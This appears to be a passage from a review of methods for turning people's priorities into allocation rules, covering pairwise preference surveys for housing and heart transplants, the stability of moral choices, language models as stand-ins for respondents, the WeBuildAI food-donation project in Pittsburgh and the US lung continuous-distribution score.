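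Each policy has 17 attributes. One is the estimated share of people still housed after a year, and two measure how simple the tree is. The other 14 concern fairness and include the results for each racial, age and gender group and for the worst-off group of each kind. None of them measures the gap between groups, so a respondent could favour the worst-off group but could not directly ask for outcome parity.

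Surveys of this kind usually stop at around ten questions because people get tired. Ten answers aren't enough to determine 17 weights, so the method is used only to find a good policy. Suppose an agency knows that a policymaker's weight on exits lies between 0.67 and 0.8. It must choose between policy P, which achieves 75% exits and serves 45% of the most vulnerable, and policy Q, which achieves 65% exits and serves 68% of the most vulnerable. At the lower end of the range, Q scores 66 points and P scores 65. At the upper end, P scores 69 and Q scores 65.6. Choosing P would therefore lose the policymaker at most 1 point, while choosing Q could lose 3.4, so the agency can recommend P without knowing the exact weight.

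The largest possible loss from a recommendation is its maximum regret. The software selects questions that will keep maximum regret small even if the answers are as unhelpful as possible. The researchers also tried a more cautious criterion, which maximises the lowest score the recommended policy could get. In the example, this criterion selects Q, whose lowest score is 65.6, over P, whose lowest is 65. An agency that wants protection against the worst case therefore still has to specify whether that means the largest regret or the lowest score.

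Vayanos and colleagues used real client records in the test but simulated the 50 respondents, giving each random weights. When the answers contained no errors, seven questions were enough to find each person's best policy out of the 25. When the answers contained errors, the recommended policy ranked sixth or better. If the software had to choose all its questions in advance, one well-chosen question limited regret more than ten random ones did on average.

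These results show that the questions are efficient for people who weigh attributes and add them up, as the simulated respondents were designed to do. The policies' results were also estimates, because no agency had run the policies. The team planned to put the questions to LAHSA's policymakers.

### Asking about results instead of patients

Freedman and colleagues asked decision-level questions about who should be served, such as whether patient A or patient B should get the kidney. US transplant officials took a similar approach when they set priorities for donor lungs. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that asking such questions confuses means with ends. They prefer outcome-level questions about which overall results are better.

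A person might choose the sicker patient in every pair and still dislike the overall result, because very sick patients may live only a short time after the operation. Outcome-level questions ask the person directly whether they would accept fewer years of life gained in return for fewer deaths on the waiting list. Software can then look for the policy that comes closest to what they want. But the answers can't reflect anything the questions leave out. In housing, for example, clients asked only about exit rates couldn't say that they want a known place in the queue.

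Zilberstein and colleagues chose six outcomes with the help of clinical experts:

- the years of life that a recipient gains compared with staying on the waiting list, averaged over all donor hearts;
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive their first year on the list;
- the share of patients who get a heart within a year;
- the transplant rate among patients from economically distressed communities;
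- the transplant rate among patients who are biologically hard to match, such as those with blood type O;
- the average distance a heart travels.

Each screen showed two sets of results side by side and stated the differences, such as 692 fewer deaths a year. Respondents could choose either set or answer that it was too close to call.

The software has to find six weights with as few questions as possible. At the start, it treats every set of six weights that add up to 1 as possible. In the first phase, it takes a set from the centre of those still possible, builds two profiles of results that would score equally under those weights, and asks the person to choose between them. The answer rules out the weights that favour the rejected profile, as the choice between X and Y did. This phase narrows the possibilities quickly but can stall before reaching the required precision, so it ends after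 at most 30 questions.

The second phase offers only profiles in which the squares of the six results add up to 1. Among these, a person's favourite profile has its results in the same proportions as their weights, so finding the favourite gives the weights. With two outcomes, for example, someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would most like the profile that scores three times as high on the first outcome as on the second.

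The software begins this phase with millions of profiles and discards those that the earlier answers rule out. It draws a small random sample of the rest and asks the person to rank the sample through pairwise choices. The ranking implies that many other profiles can't be the favourite, so the software discards those too, without showing them. It repeats the sampling and ranking until few enough profiles remain to compare directly. If the answers contain no errors, the researchers can prove that this phase reaches the required precision and can give an upper limit on the expected number of questions.

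All of this assumes that people give each outcome a weight and add up the results. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary. If we knew only that people prefer more of each good thing to less, finding the best compromise between even two people could require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

### Weights from 26 academics

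The researchers sent the survey to members of academic communities. The 26 people who finished it needed 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Another 22 people gave up after about eight questions on average, and the researchers left them out.

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and used the average as the objective for a new allocation policy. The policy ranks waiting patients by their predicted gain in years of life plus a correction for the other outcomes. A neural network learned the correction by imitating the matches that software would have made in early 2019 with complete information about later events. The researchers tested the policy in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019. They compared it with the current US rule, which sorts patients into tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, and with a policy that always picks the patient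 who would gain the most years of life.

| Outcome | Average weight (standard deviation) | Current rule | Most years gained | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
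| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Overall score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Score relative to perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Each weight applies to a scale from the lowest to the highest value the researchers considered, such as 5 to 22 years of life gained or 50% to 100% survival on the waiting list. On those scales, the average weights imply that one more year of life per heart is worth about 4 percentage points of survival on the waiting list. A transplant official could ask patients whether they agree with that trade-off.

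The optimised policy reaches 95% of the score that perfect foresight would allow, compared with 66% for the current rule, and does better on every outcome except distance. But the respondents' weights explain little of this improvement. About nine-tenths of it comes from years of life gained, and the simple policy, which ignores the other five outcomes, reaches 92%. Using the respondents' weights mainly helped patients from distressed communities and patients who are hard to match. Hard-to-match patients would have done worse under the simple policy than under the current rule.

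The ratios also depend on where each scale starts. The scale for years of life starts at 5, and the current rule falls below that. If every scale started at zero and each extra year, percentage point and mile kept the same value, the current rule would reach about 84% of the perfect-foresight score and the optimised policy about 97%. The policies would rank in the same order, but the current rule would look much better.

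To check the weights, the researchers asked each person ten more questions, chosen at random. People's own weights predicted 75.8% of their answers, or 80% after leaving out those too close to call. The figure rises to 91.2% if a wrong prediction counts as correct whenever the two scores differ by no more than 0.1. That allowance is generous, because 0.1 is worth more than four and a half years of life per heart at the average weights, and the gap between the current rule and the optimised policy is only 0.13.

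It is hard to say whose values these weights represent. Fourteen of the 26 respondents had doctorates, 15 lived in the north-eastern United States, and none is listed as Black. The paper does not report whether any of them had needed a transplant or worked in a transplant unit. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that 26 is comparable to the number of large US transplant centres, but the respondents don't necessarily represent those centres. The sample also includes only people who were willing to finish a long, repetitive survey.

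The respondents also disagreed with each other. The weights they gave to hard-to-match patients had a standard deviation larger than their average, which suggests that a few people cared a great deal and most cared little. A survey of patients with blood type O might well have produced a higher weight. The study is good evidence that about 40 questions can produce usable weights from highly educated people who are patient enough to answer them, but weak evidence about what weights the United States should use to allocate hearts.

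A housing agency could use the same method with exits, waiting times and results by race as the outcomes. It would have to recruit clients and caseworkers as well as policymakers. It would probably also have to shorten the survey, because nearly half of an academic sample gave up, and a person answering on a borrowed phone in a shelter is unlikely to finish.

### When the same person answers differently

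Pairwise questions can reveal a person's weights only if the person's preferences are fairly steady. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's preferences are steady in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, 60 times a session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers included six of the same pairs in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs.

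Two studies analysed only people who had answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 people in one study and 52 in the other. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated pairs, and between 86% and 88% of the time on the three hard ones. At the rates for hard pairs, two answers from the same person to the same question would differ roughly one time in five. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

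In one of the hard pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose the first patient in 52.9% of all answers, but they changed their minds too often for anyone to be confident that the group preferred that patient.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds for the pair just described, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The changes weren't simply due to people having too much to compare, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five characteristics. The closeness of the decision mattered most: when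 the researchers estimated each person's weights, they found that people changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close together.

This is a problem for the whole method because close calls narrow a weight fastest, and Zilberstein and colleagues' software is designed to find them. A single changed answer can also move the estimate a long way. If the person in the first example had picked Y over X and answered the second question as before, the range for the weight on exits would have been 0 to 0.67 instead of 0.67 to 0.8.

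Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, the predictions matched on about 80% of pairs when the models came from two sessions with the same person, and on 73% when they came from different people. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the models of different people used all of their sessions. An artificial respondent that followed a fixed rule reached only 89%, which means much of the disagreement between sessions comes from having too few answers to fit a model well. The 9-point gap between 80% and 89% suggests that people also changed how they decided from one session to the next.

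The participants had no personal stake in the answers, and patients or doctors might be more consistent. The questions were also about individual decisions, and people might be more or less consistent when judging the results of a whole policy. Zilberstein and colleagues asked their check questions straight after the main survey, so their 75.8% doesn't reflect any change from one day to the next.

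### Reasoning that a weighted sum misses

People's choices can also be consistent without fitting any set of weights. A policymaker might insist on serving at least half of the most vulnerable and, beyond that, want as many exits as possible. She picks Y, with 60% on both measures, over X, with 70% exits and 40% of the most vulnerable served, which implies a weight on exits below 0.67. She then prefers a policy with 70% exits and 50% of the most vulnerable served to one with 68% and 60%, which implies a weight above 0.83. No weight fits both answers, so the software would treat one of them as an error. The agency could represent her view exactly by maximising exits subject to the constraint that at least half of the most vulnerable are served.

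Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, found that such reasoning is common. They interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation and asked each to explain three choices out loud. Two of the three choices used hard pairs from the experiment by Boerstler and colleagues.

Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or otherwise transformed a characteristic before weighing it. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached five years, because the interviewer had told them patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. For a few people, the importance of one characteristic depended on another. They counted children as a reason to favour a patient only if the children or the patient were young. One person gave more weight to waiting time when the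 two patients were similar in other ways.

People also formed their views as they talked. Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the interview. One had said a patient's ability to work should be irrelevant, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six were unsure of their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds.

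Even so, when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighting each characteristic and adding up the results came closest to what they did. They could say which characteristics mattered more but couldn't put exact numbers on them. Weights may therefore summarise many people's choices reasonably well without describing how they reach them. That may be good enough for an agency that only wants to predict choices, but it doesn't justify telling clients that the system reasons as they do.

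The interviews suggest adding a question to the surveys. Before asking people to trade exits against service to the most vulnerable, an agency can ask whether there is a level below which they would accept no trade. It can turn those answers into constraints and use pairwise questions for the remaining trade-offs.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether language models could predict people's answers better than weights do, since the models can use people's written explanations, which might reflect reasoning that weights can't capture. For each of the 13 respondents who had written explanations, they gave three language models the person's earlier choices and comments and asked for predictions on the ten check questions. The person's weights predicted 82.3% of these answers correctly. The best language model predicted 73.1% on its own and 79.2%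 when it also saw the weights.

The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers out of 130 check questions, too few to show that weights are better than a language model that has seen them. The explanations added nothing measurable in this test. One of the three models had only 7 billion parameters, and stronger models might do better.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why an agency should survey the public rather than ask a language model what the public would want. The study gave nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kidney choices from earlier experiments and compared their answers with those of the original human participants. Newer models have since replaced most of the nine, so the exact figures are out of date.

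The models mostly chose the same patient as people did when one was clearly the better candidate. They also favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did, but they differed from people in how they traded one characteristic against another. In an experiment with 289 people, participants generally put age ahead of drinking habits, while many of the models did the reverse. Two versions of the DeepSeek model chose the younger patient every time, whatever the patients' health or drinking. Some models gave little weight to dependents, and one favoured patients with fewer. In several of the hard pairs from Boerstler and colleagues, most models chose the patient most people had rejected.

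The models' answers also showed less disagreement than people's. Across 14 questions, 17% of human answers went against the majority. When the researchers put the same questions to each model 60 times, between 0.2% and 6% of its answers went against its own majority, depending on the model. This compares one model with many people, as an agency would if it replaced a survey with a model. The agency would see near-unanimity where the public is divided, and might conclude that there was nothing to discuss.

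People were also much more willing than the models to admit they couldn't decide. When the researchers added a coin-flip option, people used it fairly evenly across the questions, while most models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference.

Training on human answers helped in part. Dickerson and colleagues used 30 choices from each of 132 people to adjust four smaller models, then tested them on ten more from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when coin flips were allowed. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers did about as well, at 78% and 64%. The adjusted models did start to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped. A model trained this way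 can therefore match how often people hesitate without identifying which decisions they find hard.

An agency would still have to survey people to get the training data. Once it has their answers, a table of weights or a decision tree is easier to publish and explain than a language model and, on this evidence, predicts about as well.

### Repeated sessions, ties and error margins

Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same questions on different days when the decision is serious and the questions are hard. Repetition shows which of a person's answers are stable, and averaging over several days reduces the effect of a passing mood. They think a single session is enough for decisions where 80% to 90% stability is acceptable. The drawback of repetition is the burden on participants, as only 29 of the 82 people who joined their larger study answered everything. An agency could repeat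 just a few hard questions a week later, which would at least show how much its respondents' answers change.

A survey can also let people say that two options are equally good. If they are forced to choose, indifferent people pick almost at random, and the software treats the pick as a preference. Recording a tie also helps estimate the weights, because someone who can't choose between X and Y in the first example probably gives exits a weight of about 0.67. Vayanos and colleagues and Zilberstein and colleagues both allow this answer, though people don't use it much. Respondents in the heart study gave it on 12 of the 260 check questions.

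Ties raise a moral problem because the outcome matters to the patients even when a respondent is indifferent between them. If many respondents call a comparison a tie, the agency still needs a fair way to decide, such as waiting time or a lottery.

The third remedy is to treat each answer as approximately right. Suppose the agency assumes that a person may pick the worse option when the two scores are within 2 points of each other. Choosing X over Y then shows only that the weight on exits is above 0.6, instead of 0.67, and the second answer shows that it is below 0.84, instead of 0.8. With this wider range, P is still the safer recommendation over Q, but it could leave the policymaker up to 3.2 points worse off, instead of 1.

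The size of the margin is a guess, but the method seems to tolerate a wrong guess. Vayanos and colleagues gave their software a wrong estimate of how error-prone the simulated respondents were. The recommended policy dropped by only half a place on average among the 25 policies when the software adapted each question to the previous answers, and by about two and a half places when it fixed all the questions in advance.

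An error margin can help an agency tell real disagreement from noise. If the estimated weight on exits is between 0.6 and 0.84 for policymakers and between 0.5 and 0.7 for clients, the two groups may want the same thing, and a few more questions could settle whether they do. If the clients' range is 0.2 to 0.4, more questions won't remove the disagreement. An error margin doesn't help with the policymaker who has a firm minimum, because her answers contain no error.

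## Matching rules built from stakeholders' priorities: food donations and donor lungs

A food charity in Pittsburgh and the US transplant system have both tried to turn people's priorities into a complete matching rule. In Pittsburgh, researchers worked with 23 participants for a year and built an algorithm that applies a model of each person's views to every donation. For donor lungs, a national committee drew on a survey of 196 people and a series of simulations, and a new scoring formula took effect in 2023.

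Single-case reports like these can show that a method is workable and reveal unexpected problems. But nobody tested consultation alongside a rule written by experts, so the reports can't show that consultation led to better results.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit that passes on surplus food. When a shop or caterer offers some, a staff dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Nobody had planned this, but a dispatcher could have more than 100 donations to place on a busy day and tended to think of organisations that had taken food recently.

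The charity wanted to reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how to balance fairness against distance. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but it can leave out poorer neighbourhoods because many donors are in wealthier areas.

The researchers recruited participants through an email to the charity's contacts. Three were staff, eight came from recipient organisations, six came from donor organisations and six were drivers (counting a couple who took part together as one). All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey about their background had at least a bachelor's degree.

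The people who eat the food had no direct say. Staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests, because the charity had no contact details for clients and the researchers reasoned that clients rarely know how food reaches a pantry. A pantry manager may know very well what clients need, but also has an interest in getting more deliveries for the pantry.

### How each person built a model

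The models used eight facts about a possible match: travel time, the type of food, the number of clients the organisation serves, how long ago it last received a donation, how many it had received in three months, and the poverty rate, typical income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood. The researchers left out the organisation's type and address in case these prompted prejudice about its clients.

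Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each fact. Participants could then write an explicit rule that awarded points. For example, a driver might give 20 points to an organisation that has never had a donation and 10 to one in a very poor area, and subtract a point for every three minutes of driving. A never-served pantry in an average area, 30 minutes away, would then tie with a regularly served pantry next door to the donor in a very poor area. If the driver thinks one of them should win, the driver needs to change the points.

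Fifteen people completed the whole process. The researchers showed each person their two models without saying which was which, went through the cases where the models disagreed, and asked which one better represented the person's beliefs. Ten chose the model estimated from their answers and five chose their explicit rule. Among the 14 people who also answered 50 new questions, the estimated models predicted 83% of answers on average and the explicit rules 78%.

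The results behind these averages differed widely between individuals. For one driver, the estimated model predicted 56% of the answers and the explicit rule 80%. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his explicit rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over the estimated model, which predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices.

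The way researchers asked also affected the priorities people expressed. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but the pairwise questions reminded her of daily operations and her answers favoured short journeys. She decided that the model based on those answers was closer to what mattered in practice. If the researchers had used only explicit rules, they would have recorded her as prioritising poor areas.

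### Votes on every donation

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought the groups should have different amounts of influence. On average they gave 46 of 100 votes to the charity's staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to drivers and 11 to donors. Participants, including the donors, reasoned that staff see the whole operation, while donors have no further part after the food leaves.

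Because only three staff took part, each had about 15 votes, compared with 3 for each person from a recipient organisation and fewer than 2 for each donor. If only two organisations could take a donation and all the staff preferred the same one, that one would win unless nearly everyone else preferred the other.

The dispatcher sees the 12 highest-scoring organisations, with the average rank each group gave them, and makes the final choice. The list often included none of the groups' first choices, so seven participants asked for the software to show those too.

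Lee and colleagues tested the rule on 1,760 donations that the charity had received over five months in 2018. The table compares the rule with what dispatchers did. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one gets them all.

| Result | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
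| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the less-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing organisations at random would have given a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm achieved most of the possible gain in equality. It also shortened the typical journey, because dispatchers working from memory had overlooked organisations that were both closer and less well served. A charity that already chose carefully would probably have to accept longer drives to get more equality.

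The test was easier than real dispatching. The software ruled out organisations that were closed or didn't take the type of food being donated, but a dispatcher also has to find someone who will answer the phone and accept the delivery. The researchers also didn't compare the votes with a simple rule, such as choosing the nearest organisation that had received nothing for a month, so the results can't show how much the year of consultation contributed.

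*Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a similar project in Indiana that used no votes. Its platform helps truck drivers donate loads that a shop has rejected. The software finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has received less food so far per person served. The researchers proved that no driver travels more than three times the length of the shortest route that passes a food bank. In experiments with Indiana data, the average detour was 12%, and food was shared almost equally per person.

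Once someone has decided that the aim is equal food per person, a few lines of code can therefore spread food evenly without a consultation. The designers in Indiana chose that aim. The Pittsburgh participants could have chosen a different one, and their models favoured poorer areas.

### Trust, and what the charity adopted

All the Pittsburgh participants said they trusted the algorithm and the charity more because of the project's concern for fairness and its inclusion of several groups. One driver called it "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" and working it out alone. Eight people became more sympathetic towards the charity, some because they had found the decisions hard themselves. Staff learned that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour larger organisations, and that drivers cared less about travel time than staff had assumed.

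This is good evidence that taking part can build participants' trust, but it is little evidence about the hundreds of organisations that didn't take part. The interviewers had also built the system, and one donor said he considered it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. Openness could also reduce trust, as when another driver lost some trust in the charity after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty.

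When the paper came out, the researchers still planned to try the system in daily use. One of them, Procaccia (2026), still presents the test on past donations as the evidence of how it performs in a lecture in *Social Choice and AI*. The charity's dispatchers now use a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, part of the dispatch software that the non-profit Food Rescue Hero provides to food charities. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the tool grew out of research with Lee. It removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest by distance and time since their last donation, and dispatchers make the choice. Food Rescue Hero doesn't mention any voting by stakeholders' models.

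The tool also leaves out local need. The stated reason is that data on food insecurity are patchy across the areas where partner charities use the software. But in the Pittsburgh study, staff gave by far the most weight to travel time and the last donation, while the other groups weighted most factors about equally, so the tool resembles the staff's models more than anyone else's.

Food Rescue Hero made the tool widely available in 2024. Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that deliveries have since doubled at the quarter of sites that had the fewest. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, since sites chosen for their unusually low counts tend to move back towards the average. Doubling could also mean a small increase, such as from one delivery to two.

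### What the old lung rule valued

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the US rules on who gets a donated organ. Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that the OPTN's old lung rule sorted patients into 36 classes before ranking the people within each class. A patient 249 nautical miles from the donor with an identical blood type came ahead of a much sicker patient at 251 miles whose blood type was compatible but not identical. Continuous distribution removes the classes and ranks patients by their total points, out of 100, for several attributes.

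The committee in charge of lung policy needed weights for those attributes and began with the ones implicit in the old rule. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) fitted a statistical model of choice to the ranked lists that the old rule had produced. For lungs from adult donors, closeness to the donor accounted for 81% of the score, medical priority for 10%, blood type for 5% and the patient's age for 4%. Closeness had the largest weight because the old rule sorted patients by distance before ranking them by how ill they were.

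### The analytic hierarchy process

To find out what people wanted instead, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. People compare criteria two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (vastly more important).

Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as distance, and survival three times as important as distance. These answers are consistent and give weights of 60% for urgency, 30% for survival and 10% for distance. Most people's answers are not fully consistent. If the last answer were 5 instead of 3, no set of weights would match all three answers, so the method calculates a compromise. With three criteria, it multiplies the numbers in each criterion's row of the comparison table and takes the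 cube root, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

| | Against urgency | Against survival | Against distance | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 58% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 1.36 | 34% |
| Distance | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.32 | 8% |

Larger tables work the same way but need matrix algebra. The lung exercise had six attributes and therefore 15 comparisons. The attributes were urgency, survival after transplant, biological disadvantage (a blood type, height or immune profile that rules out many donors), being under 18, past living organ donation, and efficient placement (mostly a short distance).

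AHP is quick, and people can answer its questions without knowing any statistics. But "twice as important" has no units, so someone who rates urgency above distance hasn't said how many miles a lung should travel to reach a patient with a month less to live. Zilberstein and colleagues' objection that such questions are about the means of allocation and not its results also applies here.

### Who answered, and where they disagreed

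The public exercise ran in the summer of 2020. In a meeting summary of 15 October, OPTN (2020) reports that 44% of respondents worked in transplant hospitals and 31% (57 people) were patients, a category that included relatives, living donors and donors' families. Of those 57, 17%, or about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, DC, because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff told the committee that informed answers mattered more than a large sample.

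The summary shows no sharp split between patients and hospital staff. Most groups tended to rank children and survival after transplant near the top, urgency and biological disadvantage in the middle, and past donors and efficiency at the bottom. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and find recipients for them, were the exception. They ranked past donors highest and biological disadvantage lowest, and cared more about efficiency than other groups did.

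A larger gap separated the respondents from the lung committee, whose chair and vice-chair were both doctors. In the same exercise, the committee gave urgency about 75% of the weight and survival about 25%. Every group of respondents gave survival at least 44%, and several split the weight about equally.

Part of this gap between doctors and the public came from the wording, which led them to answer different questions, rather than from a conflict of values. The exercise defined survival as living for one year after the transplant. Nearly all recipients do, so committee members who took the definition literally saw little reason to give survival much weight. Many respondents, however, wrote comments about living longer than that. In its summary of the committee's next meeting, on 21 October, OPTN (2020) notes that members would have answered differently about long-term survival.

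At that meeting, staff translated the weights into exchange rates. Under the old rule, having one day less to live without a transplant was worth as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. Under the public's weights it was worth 27 miles, and under the committee's weights it was worth 47. One member found these figures unsettling and said their answers would have differed if the questions had included numbers. Staff had considered a survey with detailed scenarios, but thought AHP would work better for patients. But a member reported that some patients found AHP stressful and felt they were "playing God".

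The committee then discussed most of the pairs and took informal votes. Thirteen of 15 members put children's access above urgency. Supporters cited "fair innings", the idea that a 14-year-old has had less of a life than a 50-year-old. A doubter asked how anyone could justify passing over a 19-year-old close to death for a 17-year-old. Ten of 15 wanted to drop the priority for past donors, and one asked why donating a kidney should count for more than adopting a child. The final score still gives past donors 5 points.

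### From answers to a formula

The committee treated the survey as advice. It asked analysts to simulate four sets of weights: two close to the survey results, one favouring short distances and one favouring people who are hard to match. Researchers at MIT used machine learning to map the trade-offs between goals and found, for example, that raising children's priority above 30% brought children no further benefit. The committee also replaced one-year survival with five-year survival, after an analysis found that the longer prediction was about as reliable.

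A second round of simulations compared six more sets of weights, which varied the balance between urgency and survival and gave efficiency 10%, 15% or 20%. All six reduced predicted deaths on the waiting list. According to slides from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021), 10% was chosen because it produced the smallest differences in transplant rates between regions, and because higher weights on efficiency led to more deaths. The committee proposed one of the six sets unchanged, with 25 points each for urgency and survival, 20 for children, 15 for biological disadvantage, 10 for efficiency and 5 for past donors.

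| | Old rule | Committee's answers | Public's answers | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on efficiency or distance | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Weight on age | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Urgency compared with survival | 2 to 1 | about 3 to 1 | about 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

On these three points, the 2023 score is closer to the public's answers than to the committee's. The survey may not have decided this, since simulations and the change to five-year survival also favoured the same choices. But it clearly helped to show how far the old rule was from what respondents wanted.

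Weights don't fully determine the trade-offs, because each attribute also needs a scale that turns facts into points. Survival points rise by 5 for each additional year a patient is expected to live, up to five years after the transplant. Being under 18 is worth 20 points, as much as four more years of expected life. Urgency points follow a curve, and nobody asked the 196 respondents about its shape. A patient expected to live only half of the coming year without a transplant gets about 4 of the 25 points, and patients closer to death get more.

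### What happened after 2023

The new score came into use on 9 March 2023, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US organ allocation systems. Blood type soon became a problem because patients with type O can normally take lungs only from type O donors, while those lungs suit patients of every type. Type O patients therefore face more competition for fewer organs. OPTN changed the blood-type points in September 2023. By 2025, patients with type O got the full 5 points, type B about 2.2, type A 0.3 and type AB none.

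Unequal access for type O patients remained a concern, but it was harder to measure because more lungs were being allocated out of order. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes this rise since 2023. If hospitals and procurement organisations skip people on the list, changing the points may not have the intended effect. The board decided to address out-of-order allocation before making any more changes for blood type.

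On 20 November 2025 it used its emergency powers to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion. The change, which has applied since 7 May 2026, is meant to shorten journeys and reduce the number of hospitals near the top of each list, so that staff have less reason to depart from the order.

Besides the 5-point increase, OPTN replaced the distance scale. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored 1.25 points less than one 400 miles away, which was worth three months of expected survival. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points, or nearly two years of expected survival. The published weights alone don't show most of this change.

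The score's effect on patients is less clear. Alcorn put the predicted fall in waiting-list deaths at more than a third, but that figure came from simulations that assumed staff would follow the list. In its update, OPTN lists five periods to compare, from before the new score to after the emergency change, and promises monthly figures on deaths, transplants and distances, but it gives no results. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* reports that 3,710 people joined the waiting list in 2024, while surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors. Those totals depend heavily on how many people donate, so they can't show whether the score ranks patients well.

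Continuous distribution has been introduced more slowly for other organs, although OPTN's board adopted it in 2018 as the framework for all of them. OPTN ran the same kind of exercise for kidneys in early 2022, with 431 participants, and added waiting time to the attributes (OPTN, 2022). In October 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues described continuous distribution as in use for lungs and under consideration for hearts.

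### Who decided, and who could change the rule

Neither project included many of the people with the most at stake. The Pittsburgh researchers left out the people who eat the donated food, and only about ten of the lung respondents were waiting for a transplant or close to someone who was. Both projects relied heavily on professionals and on whoever happened to receive an invitation.

The Pittsburgh participants had much more control over the design than the people who answered the lung exercise. The Pittsburgh system used votes from the participants' models, and participants decided how much each group should count, although the researchers chose the list of facts. The people who answered the lung exercise only gave advice, and the committee and board made the decisions. Yet the lung exercise contributed to a rule that orders patients across the whole country, while the food charity's software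 ranks organisations without the participants' votes. The lung committee's board had already told it to write a points score, so the committee could use the answers. In Pittsburgh, the researchers built the system before anyone had settled whether the charity would use it.

Participants in Pittsburgh could answer more questions and retrain their models, and 13 did. This affects donations only if the charity uses the models. The lung score is easier to revise because its weights and formulas are public and separate. AOPO, the association of organ procurement organisations, welcomed being able to adjust the weights as conditions change.

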